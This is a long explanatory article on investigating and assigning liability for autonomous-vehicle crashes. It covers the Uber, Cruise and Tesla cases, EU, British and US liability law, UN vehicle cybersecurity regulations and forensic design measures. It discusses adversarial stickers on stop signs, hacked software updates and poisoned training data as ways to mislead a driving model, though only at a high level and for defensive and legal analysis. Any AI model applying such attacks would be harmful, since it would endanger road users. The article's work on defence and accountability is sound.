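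The classification history pointed to two design decisions that engineers could change, which a record of speed and braking would not have revealed. It explained the software's behaviour but did not settle who was most to blame. The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

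Researchers have deliberately caused the same kind of relabelling, so investigators could not have ruled out an attack from the labels alone. They would also have needed the raw sensor data and the network messages.

### Cruise: half of the crash

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. An engineering firm hired for the inquiry found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of staying where it was.

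Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The day after the crash, its staff tried to play the full video to officials over an unreliable internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits the same month. A law firm hired by Cruise later blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, among other failings. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

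The recording could mislead without anyone altering it. The robotaxi made its worst decision after its first stop, so an account that ended there would have made the car seem merely unlucky. The investigator in the stop-sign case should therefore ask for data from well before and well after the collision, and view the original files herself.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the missing snapshot

On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

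According to Electrek (2025), which drew on the trial transcript, the car sent Tesla a file known as a collision snapshot within about three minutes of the crash. The file contained video, internal network messages and crash data. The car then marked its own copy for deletion. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the file.

In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how the lawyers got the crash data. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a drive and told him that the data were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony because the computer had transmitted data during the visit. An engineer for the victims warned that switching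 on the computer could start software updates and endanger the stored snapshot of the crash.

In 2024 the lawyers recovered the computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the lawyers, objected. The two sides eventually agreed that he could examine the data. Working from a forensic copy, he found the crucial data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the upload.

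What happened to the copy on Tesla's servers is still unclear. Tesla said in court that it had held the data all along, but a manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted them. Electrek calls Tesla's conduct deception, while the company's lawyer said it had been "clumsy". The judge, Beth Bloom, did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to pay for recovering them.

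The snapshot showed that the software had detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres), and had planned a path straight through the Tahoe. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) adds that the car correctly detected that it was leaving the drivable area, but gave no alert and did not start emergency braking.

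Both sides claimed that the recording supported their case. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, and the victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned him. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. If a warning had sounded 170 feet from the Tahoe, and McGee had taken one second to react and then braked at 8 m/s², he would still have hit it at roughly 44 mph. A useful warning would have had to come earlier, perhaps when the software recognised that the road was ending. Tesla's argument likewise works only if an attentive driver could have noticed the danger before the software detected the vehicle.

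In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts the award against the company at $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and in November it was still asking the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side replies that Autopilot's reputation misled McGee about its safety and that defects in the car contributed (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

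A similar question has come up in 2026. Marquette University Law School compares the case with a later fatal crash in which Michael Butler's Tesla left the road at 73 mph and hit a large stationary object. As of June, nobody had established what Butler was doing at the time. Investigators might be able to tell from the car's data whether its software again detected the edge of the road and kept driving.

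Outsiders may now find it harder to recover such data. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened access to crash data, and that he couldn't repeat the extraction on a car that crashed today. Stronger protection helps if it keeps intruders from altering the evidence. But if only the manufacturer can unlock the computer, the van driver's expert would need the manufacturer's cooperation or a court order to learn whether the robotaxi had been attacked.

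## Who is legally responsible when an attack contributes to a crash?

The van driver needs money for treatment and lost wages long before an investigator finishes examining the robotaxi's computers. Whether he can get it without knowing the cause depends largely on where the crash happened. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it was careful, while negligence requires the claimant to show that somebody was careless. The European Union, Great Britain and the United States combine the two differently.

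An attacker could contribute to the crash by putting stickers on the stop sign, or by breaking into the company's update server and using it to send the robotaxi a model that ignores stop signs.

| | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays first | The robotaxi's motor insurer, under national law | The robotaxi's insurer, by statute | The van driver's own insurance, or the company's insurer in a settlement |
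| What the van driver must prove | Against the manufacturer: a defect, his injury and the link between them, with help from presumptions | That the robotaxi was driving itself and at least partly caused the crash | A defect or carelessness, his injury and the link between them |
| Effect of the attacker's act | None on the manufacturer's liability, if the car was defective | None on the insurer's duty to pay him | May reduce or end the company's liability |
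| Who can recover later | The insurer from the manufacturer; liable firms from one another | The insurer from anyone liable to the van driver | Insurers from the company; companies from one another, depending on the state |

### European Union: was the car defective?

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm that defective products cause to people. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). A robotaxi on the road by then stays under the old directive of 1985, unless perhaps a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product. The definition of a manufacturer includes firms that make products for their own use, so a company that operates the robotaxis it builds is covered even if it never sells one.

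The van driver could claim against the manufacturer for his wrist injury and lost earnings, but not for the van if he uses it only for work. He would probably claim first from the robotaxi's motor insurer, since EU law requires cover for injuries to others. National law decides whether keepers are liable without fault, as they are in Germany. An insurer that pays him can take over his claim against the manufacturer.

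A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, any ability it has to keep learning after sale, and cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The recitals, which explain the articles, add that a cybersecurity vulnerability can itself make a product defective (Council of the EU, 2024).

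In the sticker case nobody broke into the car, so the van driver might struggle to show a breach of a cybersecurity requirement. He doesn't need to if he can show that the public has a right to expect a robotaxi to stop at a sign that people can still read. He would probably succeed, especially as researchers have published sticker attacks for years. If the attacker had removed the sign and nothing else indicated a stop, a careful human might have driven on too. The car might then not be defective, and the van driver's only claim might be against the attacker.

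If the car was defective, the attacker's contribution to the crash doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the van driver. The Council of the EU illustrates this rule with the example of somebody exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A court might consider the attacker 90% to blame and still order the manufacturer to pay the whole sum. The injured person's own negligence can reduce that sum, for instance if they owned the car and failed to install a security update.

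The hacked update is harder to classify. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. This defence isn't available for defects in software, or for missing safety updates, if they are within the manufacturer's control. The European Parliament and Council define control partly as supplying an update or consenting to its supply, and partly as being able to supply updates. The company neither supplied the hacked update nor consented to its supply, but it was able to supply updates.

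Courts have not settled which part matters when an intruder installs the update. But the van driver could avoid that question by arguing that the defect was the weakness that let the intruder in. The company's defence would probably fail if that weakness existed when the car went into service, or if the company later failed to supply a patch needed for safety.

The manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company's engineers knew. This argument would probably fail for a published sticker attack, but it might succeed for a new kind of attack.

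### What he has to prove under the directive

The van driver has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. He starts at a disadvantage because the company holds most of the evidence. If he presents enough to make his claim plausible, such as the police photograph of the sign and a video of the robotaxi driving past it, the court must order the company to disclose its relevant evidence. That might include the camera images, the perception output and test results for altered signs.

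The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand, which would be useful if the raw evidence were several gigabytes of network messages.

The court must presume a defect if the company doesn't disclose what it should, if the car breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the car obviously malfunctions in ordinary circumstances. Lacking a recorder that the law requires counts as a breach of a safety rule. If the malfunction involved a sign covered in stickers, the company would surely dispute that the circumstances were ordinary.

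The duty to disclose applies only to evidence at the company's disposal. If the robotaxi had routinely overwritten its raw images before anyone asked for them, the company could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The van driver would then need another presumption, which applies when proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure. He would have to show only that a defect was likely or, if the difficulty was in proving causation, that the defect was a likely cause of his injury.

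The Council of the EU lists machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings among the sources of this difficulty. The van driver doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even how its opacity makes his case harder. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the robotaxi had recognised the sign and that its brakes failed because a third party had cut them. It would still have to show that the car was otherwise safe.

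### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to do so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's update written less than four months before the deadline, lists three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and five with no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, the van driver might have to rely on older national rules, which judges would interpret in line with the directive where they could.

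Germany's parliament held its first reading of the bill on 4 March 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's update *Germany* (2026). The new law should take effect there on 9 December.

National versions of the directive will differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier to show excessive difficulty, although it's unclear whether the directive allows this. Finland also excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for products like cars. The victim of a completely new attack might therefore win in Finland and lose in Germany on the same facts.

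The directive doesn't help much with claims against a road authority that ignored the stickers for a month, or a careless fleet operator that didn't make the car. These claims usually depend on fault under national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have helped with some of them. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

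The European Commission withdrew the proposed AI liability directive because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. The official notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A European Parliament committee had already called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

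### Great Britain: the insurer pays first

Under the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The van driver would only have to show that the vehicle partly caused the accident, not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer would therefore have to pay in both versions of the crash, even if the police never found the attacker. It could pay less if the van driver was partly to blame, for example by speeding.

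The insurer can refuse cover for some software problems, but only to people the policy insures. Suppose a private owner installed forbidden software, or ignored an update she knew was critical to safety, and this directly caused a crash. The insurer could refuse to pay for her injuries. It would still have to pay the van driver, but could recover the money from her as far as the policy allowed. It could not refuse her claim or recover money from her because of a hacked update she knew nothing about.

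However, the Act might not cover every hack. Under it, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it. If an intruder steered the robotaxi remotely, as the researchers did with the Jeep, the insurer could argue that an individual was in control. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces that definition, so that a vehicle will count as driving itself whenever an authorised automation feature is on. This probably closes the gap for most such attacks.

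The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on an official list, which the 2024 Act will replace with authorisation. Anyone harmed by any other vehicle has to use the ordinary law. Ministers decide when the 2024 Act takes effect, and its provisions weren't yet in force when the law firm SHMA wrote *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (2025).

After paying the van driver, the insurer can recover from anyone who was liable to him. It might claim against the manufacturer, the developer of the perception model or the attacker, but it has to prove that they were liable. In Great Britain, that means showing negligence or using the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's old directive and doesn't include the new presumptions. (Northern Ireland has to adopt the new EU directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.)

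The British scheme thus moves the problem of proof from the van driver to an insurer with lawyers and engineers. Atkinson (2020), in *Autonomous cars*, expected more lawsuits, and more complex ones, involving manufacturers, software companies, suppliers and mapping agencies. An insurer might decide not to pay for experts over one broken wrist, but claims from a hacked fleet would justify the cost.

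### The company that answers to the regulator

The 2024 Act also requires every authorised automated vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can order the company to prevent similar ones, compensate people affected or pay a penalty.

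A vehicle commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence with a person in control, regardless of what that person was thinking. Running a stop sign that has stickers on it but is still legible would probably count. The company can't receive these orders if a licensed operator wholly caused the infraction by failing to meet the requirements placed on operators. The Act contains no similar exception for infractions caused by an attacker, although the company could appeal against an unreasonable order. The government must also have arrangements for finding the causes of incidents that might call for enforcement.

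The 2024 Act extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to the software that drives it. It also creates an offence in England and Wales that covers both versions of the crash. Existing law prohibits interfering with vehicles or traffic signs when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Under the new offence, an attacker whose interference makes an authorised vehicle commit an infraction that kills or seriously injures somebody faces a maximum sentence of 14 years.

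The prosecutor would have to prove every one of these steps. A broken wrist might not be a serious enough injury. The defence could also argue that a few stickers weren't obviously dangerous, because people could still read the sign and most such attacks had failed in tests on production cars.

### United States: when a crime breaks the chain

American product liability and negligence law is mostly state law, so the outcome depends on where the robotaxi crashed. The van driver could claim that the car's design was defective. In many states, he would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the car wasn't reasonably safe without it. Courts in other states ask whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or allow either test.

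His expert might propose that the robotaxi also stop wherever its map shows a stop sign. She could test this by comparing how often the car stops at altered signs with and without the map check, which doesn't require understanding the perception model's internals. The company could reply that maps go out of date and that unnecessary stops cause rear-end collisions.

In a negligence claim, the van driver would instead have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. He could use emails, test reports and budgets, which a jury can read. The model's opacity is more of a problem when he has to prove that the carelessness caused the crash. If the company carelessly left altered signs out of its training images, for example, he would have to show that a model trained on such signs would have recognised this one. That might require training a new model, and the company could still argue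 that the new model differed in other ways.

The company would also argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, meaning an event that breaks the chain of causation. Under a widely used rule, a crime breaks the chain unless the company should have foreseen that its conduct would give somebody an opportunity to commit it. A crime usually doesn't break the chain if the danger of such a crime is what made the company's conduct careless.

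*Stahlecker v. Ford* (2003) shows how this defence can succeed. A tyre failure on a Ford Explorer left the driver stranded at night in Nebraska, where a stranger assaulted and murdered her. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that the crime broke the causal link between the tyre failure and her death. Tyre makers must guard against crashes, but the court did not extend that duty to crimes by strangers.

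In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed several cities' lawsuits over thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars to proceed despite this defence. Many of the cars lacked an immobiliser, a device that stops an engine from starting without the right key, and online videos had shown people how to steal them. The ruling did not decide whether the companies were liable.

The hacked update resembles the second dispute more than the first. Companies secure update servers to keep intruders out, so a company that neglected to do so could hardly call an intrusion unforeseeable. The sticker attack is similar if the company's mistake was failing to prepare for altered signs. Every experiment that exposes a weakness in a manufacturer's cars, including experiments by its own staff, makes a later attack easier to foresee. A manufacturer that avoided testing for this reason would still have to explain why published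 research had not made the attack foreseeable.

Even if the chain of causation holds, some states let a jury assign part of the fault to people who aren't in court. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided fault between the driver and the carmaker. Suppose a jury sets the van driver's losses at $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to an unknown attacker and 40% to the company. If each party owes only its own share, the van driver receives $40,000 from the company. In a state that holds the company responsible for the whole sum, he receives $100,000, as he would in principle under the EU directive. States also disagree about whether a jury may compare carelessness with a deliberate crime.

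### Hacking cases without a hack

American courts have considered the risk of vehicle hacking mostly in cases where nobody had hacked the plaintiffs' cars. In *Cahen v. Toyota*, owners sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors over weaknesses in their cars' internal networks. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2017, ruling that the risk of a future hack was too speculative to count as an injury.

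In *Flynn v. FCA*, which followed the Jeep demonstration, owners argued that they had overpaid for vehicles with a security flaw. The case lasted about seven years, until another federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that they had not supported the alleged overpayment with evidence when the companies challenged it.

The van driver wouldn't have this problem, because a broken wrist is plainly an injury. But these rulings give him little guidance on whether a hacked car is defective or how to divide fault. No reported judgment in any of the three systems seems to have decided who must pay for a crash caused by an attack on a learned model.

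### Would strict liability make explanation unnecessary?

One argument for strict liability is that compensating every victim is cheaper than investigating the cause of each crash. The earlier calculation used invented figures of 1,000 natural misreadings of stop signs and 5 caused by tampering. If each led to a crash costing €15,000, paying all 1,005 victims would cost about €15.1 million, of which the attacks would account for €75,000. Investigating every crash to separate attacks from natural errors, at €60,000 each, would cost about €60 million.

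This argument is mostly right about compensation. The robotaxi drove past a legible sign, and the van driver would have a similar claim against the same manufacturer whether stickers or low sun caused the failure. The company also has an incentive to reduce crashes, since it pays for them all. It can spread the cost across its passengers, whereas the van driver would bear his loss alone.

However, the EU directive still requires a defect, and the British insurer can still argue that the car it insures didn't cause the crash. Strict liability shortens the inquiry but doesn't eliminate it. The firms also need to know the cause to divide the loss among themselves. Under the directive, a supplier isn't liable for a defective component if the defect comes from the design of the finished car or the car maker's instructions, so an insurer or car maker trying to recover what it paid may need the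 messages between modules that the van driver could do without. The car maker can also agree in advance not to recover from a small software company.

A criminal court would need more certainty than a civil one. In the earlier example, the probability of an attack was about 91% if the camera image showed a known sticker pattern. That would be enough for a civil claim that requires an attack to be more likely than not, but probably not for a conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. With ordinary stickers the probability was 29%, too low for either. A prosecutor would also have to show who put the stickers there.

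Prevention is the strongest reason to keep looking for the cause. If a hacked update has reached 2,000 robotaxis, compensating the van driver does not protect anyone else from them. The company has to know whether to retrain the model, check signs against the map or secure its server. If it wrongly blames the model, it may send out a corrected version from a server that the intruder still controls. It would be wasteful to investigate all 1,005 crashes or to investigate none, so a regulator could reasonably require full inquiries into deaths, clusters and crashes with signs of tampering, and accept less investigation of the rest.

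### Is anyone fairly to blame?

The responsibility gap is also a moral problem. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term for harm caused by learning machines that nobody can sufficiently predict or control. Developers don't choose a learned model's individual decisions and may be unable to foresee them, while the passenger took no action. It can therefore seem unfair to hold anybody responsible, but equally unfair to leave the harm unaccounted for.

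Compensation avoids part of this problem because a party can be required to pay without being accused of wrongdoing. The British insurer, for example, has to pay even though it has done nothing wrong. A careful manufacturer may still object to paying for a stranger's crime, but if it doesn't pay, the loss usually falls on the van driver, who was at least as careful and earned nothing from the robotaxi. If no one is liable, or the liable party can't pay, the directive allows countries to use a compensation scheme, preferably one not funded with public money.

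Blame requires something such as intention or carelessness. An attack usually narrows the moral gap that exists when nobody is to blame for a harm, because whoever altered the sign or the software deserves blame even if the police never find them. A manufacturer that left its update server open can also deserve some blame. The gap is most worrying when a well-tested model makes an ordinary error and every human involved took reasonable care.

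The opposite danger is that the blame falls on whoever was closest to the crash. After the 2018 Uber crash, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge the company. There was some basis for blaming the driver, because she had been looking at her phone, but she had no part in the decision to delay the car's braking.

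Under Britain's 2024 Act, a person in the driver's seat of an authorised vehicle isn't criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. She loses this protection if she is asked to take over and doesn't do so in the time allowed, or if she deliberately interfered with the car to use the system where it wasn't authorised. The protection wouldn't have covered Uber's safety driver, because the Act doesn't count a vehicle as self-driving if somebody has to monitor it.

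## What do accountability rules require of a vehicle's security design?

Liability law determines who pays after a robotaxi hits a van. Other rules apply before the robotaxi can be sold and for as long as it stays on the road, and they affect whether investigators will have evidence to examine. These rules require forensic readiness, which means designing a system so that usable evidence survives an incident. The requirements are general and leave most of the design to the manufacturer.

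The requirements depend largely on how a country allows cars onto the market. EU countries use type approval, in which an authority tests and certifies a vehicle type before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### The duty to be able to analyse an attack

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval. The manufacturer must have processes for supplying data to analyse attempted or successful attacks, and the vehicle type must have technical measures that make this forensic analysis possible. The approval authority must check the manufacturer's documents to verify that both exist.

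The authority must also test a vehicle, but it tests only a sample of the security measures, concentrating on the highest risks. It doesn't have to stage an attack and check whether the manufacturer can reconstruct it from the logs. That would be a much better test than reading documents, because people tend to notice a gap in a log only when they need the missing entry.

After sale, the manufacturer must still monitor its cars continually, including through their logs, deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. The company's cybersecurity certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner if the reports are inadequate. Vehicle types that depend on the certificate may then lose their approval.

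The approval documents must remain available for at least ten years after production ends, but the regulation sets no minimum period for keeping an individual car's logs. Ten years from now, an authority could still look up how the robotaxi's recorder was supposed to work, but the recording of the crash might no longer exist.

UNECE's list of threats covers most of the entry points described earlier, including false satellite signals, malicious messages on the internal network and fabricated updates. It does not include altered road signs or poisoned training data, but manufacturers also have to consider other relevant risks. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components". A sticker on a road sign affects the perception computer through the camera, so a company would have a weak argument that the sticker threatens only painted metal.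 An authority could reasonably reject a risk assessment that leaves out sticker attacks, since examples have been published for years.

### Which software was driving

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, names ISO 24089 as the closest industry standard.

For an investigator, the most useful part of No. 156 is the RXSWIN, an identification number for software that matters to a type approval. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, and data for checking that nobody has altered them. Either anyone with the right equipment can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port, or the manufacturer has to declare the software versions to the authority. The manufacturer also has to protect the number against unauthorised changes.

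After the stop-sign crash, the investigator could read the number, ask for the register and compare the car's software with the approved version. However, the number has to change only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. If the manufacturer retrained the perception model without needing such an approval, the old and new models could share a number. The register should still distinguish them, but a crash recording that contained only the number wouldn't show which model was running. Storing a 32-byte hash of the exact model with every recording would identify it.

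According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN task force was still revising its documents on these numbers in 2026.

### A safety case for a stop sign

Regulation No. 185, which should take effect in late January 2027 unless too many countries object, adds duties specific to automated driving systems (ADS). Manufacturers need a safety management system, meaning company processes for finding and reducing dangers over the life of the ADS. UN News (2026) reports that auditors will check these processes. Manufacturers must also have a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and report what goes wrong.

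A co-chair of the drafting group told the UN's vehicle forum that the rules rely on these three things more than on strict pass-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The general standard is that an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026).

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the robotaxi, it might claim that the car stops at every stop sign a careful driver could recognise, including damaged ones. The argument might be that the perception model recognises most of these signs and the map supplies the rest. The evidence would be results from tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads, including tests with altered signs.

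An investigator could use the safety case without understanding any of the model's parameters. She could check whether it mentions altered road signs and, if it accepts the risk, judge whether a careful company would have found the reasons good enough.

The weakness is that the company writes the argument itself. Sidley notes that the draft of the parallel global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, so two authorities could accept very different evidence about the same sign. UN experts have drafted a guidance document to reduce such differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum is not due to consider adopting it until March 2027. That is about two months after the rules should start to apply.

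GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UK has also found requirements in No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. A second drafting group will work on changes, possibly including some for end-to-end models, but its deadline for proposals is January 2029. Security assessments of early robotaxis under No. 185 will probably depend largely on what each authority thinks to ask.

### Would the company report the stickers?

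An annex to the regulation lists the occurrences that manufacturers must report, and countries have been negotiating over how to interpret it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal for the guidance would require manufacturers to report any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant computer, whereas the earlier wording required the computer to have been compromised. An attack that uses stickers still doesn't easily fit the broader wording, because the attacker doesn't touch a computer.

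They fit better under another proposed passage, which covers performance limitations that affect the driving task and create an unreasonable risk (GlobalAutoRegs summarises it). So the company might truthfully report the crash as a perception problem. If someone altered signs in five towns, the authority could receive five reports of poor perception and none of an attack. The pattern would be easier to find if every report had a box for suspected interference and included the camera image.

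The report also has to reach the right authority, because under No. 155 one authority can certify the company's security processes while another approves the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry associations have proposed that every authority involved receive the manufacturer's reports. But they opposed making a single authority responsible for both certification and vehicle approval, arguing that companies would need to have the same processes approved two or three times.

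Suppliers raise a similar difficulty. A UK paper considers approving an ADS separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell one approved system to several carmakers. GlobalAutoRegs lists benefits, including independent audits and fewer repeated assessments, and problems, including withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. After a crash, a carmaker might be unable to explain its car's decision because the supplier had withheld the evidence.

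### The EU AI Act reaches cars indirectly

The EU's AI Act covers much of what UN Regulation No. 155 leaves out. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems include automatic logging, good management of training data and, where appropriate, measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples. A robotaxi's perception model looks like an obvious candidate for the high-risk category.

But most of these requirements don't apply to cars directly. The Act lists motor vehicles among products that have their own approval laws, and nearly all of its duties don't apply to the products on that list. Instead, it amends the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules for automated vehicles. Those rules can be weaker or stronger than the Act's own. Until the Commission writes them, a robotaxi with poor logs doesn't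 breach the Act's article on logging.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022, before the Act. They already require a safety management system, and manufacturers must report specified data from vehicles in use, according to EUR-Lex. A duty to test against altered signs would fit most naturally in a revision of these rules.

Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay probably changes little for the robotaxi, because those duties didn't apply to it directly. But the delay may give the Commission less reason to hurry with the vehicle rules.

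### Germany, China and the United States

Germany has one of the clearest duties to report an attack. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required the manufacturer of a vehicle with autonomous driving functions to inform federal and state authorities without delay if it discovers manipulation of the vehicle, its electronics or the systems connected to it. A manufacturer that found an intruder in its update server could not wait for the annual report required by UN Regulation No. 155. Stickers placed on a road sign to mislead the vehicle would probably not count as manipulation, since they change neither the vehicle nor anything connected to it.

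The duty to report begins when the manufacturer discovers the manipulation, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. UN Regulation No. 155 reduces this problem by requiring manufacturers to monitor for attacks, provided someone checks how well they do it.

China has mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495), software updates (GB 44496) and recorders for automated driving (GB 44497), which took effect in January 2026. That month, its representative told a UN working party that a further national regulation on automated driving systems would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Detailed rules make it easier to compare two manufacturers' recorders, but they can go out of date because regulators can't foresee every attack.

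In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve an automated driving system. The order doesn't cover an attack that makes a robotaxi brake hard but causes no crash. NHTSA can also seek a recall over a safety defect, and the Jeep demonstration showed that a security flaw can lead to a recall.

Beyond that, most of what NHTSA expects of an ADS is voluntary guidance, which it began to revise on 31 July 2026. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter, and the public can comment until at least July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including safety cases, remote assistance, post-crash behaviour, and data recording and reporting. None has cybersecurity in its title, although NHTSA has separate, non-binding advice on it.

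Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, partly because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. The firm still expects the text to influence American manufacturers, since those that sell cars worldwide may prefer to meet one standard everywhere. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would give NHTSA more authority over automated vehicles.

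### A management system for AI

The Dutch proposal of October 2026 would add an AI management system to the three management systems that manufacturers need for safety, cybersecurity and updates. The new system would cover training data throughout its life, the development and testing of models, control over changes, and monitoring on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would avoid special AI tests for each product.

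Good record-keeping would help most with a poisoned model. In the "SHOP" scenario, a manufacturer with well-kept data records could find every image from one town in an afternoon. Without those records, the images might still exist, but nobody could tell which model they had influenced.

The proposal would help much less with stickers on signs, because a company can document every step of its training perfectly and still produce a model that misreads a sign with tape on it. The proposal avoids product tests because models and attacks change often, which is a fair concern. But an authority could test each new version on a few hundred altered signs that the manufacturer hasn't seen, and change the signs every year. These tests would provide evidence about the model itself and cost little compared with a new approval.

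Manufacturers may also object to a fourth audit. They already complain about repeated approvals, and the four systems would overlap, since a poisoned model is a data, security and safety problem.

### Building the evidence into the car

None of these duties tells an engineer what to build. The table gives one reasonable design, although others could satisfy the same rules.

| Duty | Design measure | Evidence it leaves |
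|---|---|---|
| Analyse attacks (No. 155) | A recorder separate from the driving computer | Entries that a later intruder can't erase from the driving computer |
| Identify software (No. 156) | Signed models, with a hash in every recording | The exact model that made the decision |
| Manage AI development (Dutch proposal) | A history for each training image | Who supplied, recorded and labelled it |
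| Control hazards (No. 185) | Cross-checks between sensors and the map | Each disagreement, with the raw data |
| Avoid unreasonable risk (No. 185) | An independent monitor and a safe fallback | What the monitor detected and why it stepped in |
| Detect attacks (No. 155) | Intrusion alerts on the same clock as driving decisions | Whether a break-in came before or after an error |

A separate recorder has its own small computer and memory. The driving computer can send it entries over a one-way link but can't change or delete old ones. As with any log, an intruder who takes over the driving computer could still send false entries. The recorder also needs its own power, because a collision may cut the main supply. If it draws 20 watts and takes 10 seconds to finish writing, it needs 200 joules, about 2% of the energy in an AA battery. The extra processor, memory and wiring would cost considerably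 more than this backup power.

A signed model carries a digital signature that the car checks before loading the model. If the signing key is stored on the update server, an intruder who takes over the server can sign a harmful model. The company should therefore keep the key on a machine with no network connection and require two employees to approve each release. Even then, a valid signature proves only that the company approved the model, and the company may approve a poisoned model without knowing it.

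### Recording disagreements

A vehicle can use cross-checks to decide when to save evidence, even without a collision. Suppose the robotaxi's map shows a stop sign where its perception model reports a speed limit. The disagreement triggers the car to keep 14 seconds of raw images from the front camera, about 5 gigabytes at the rate calculated earlier.

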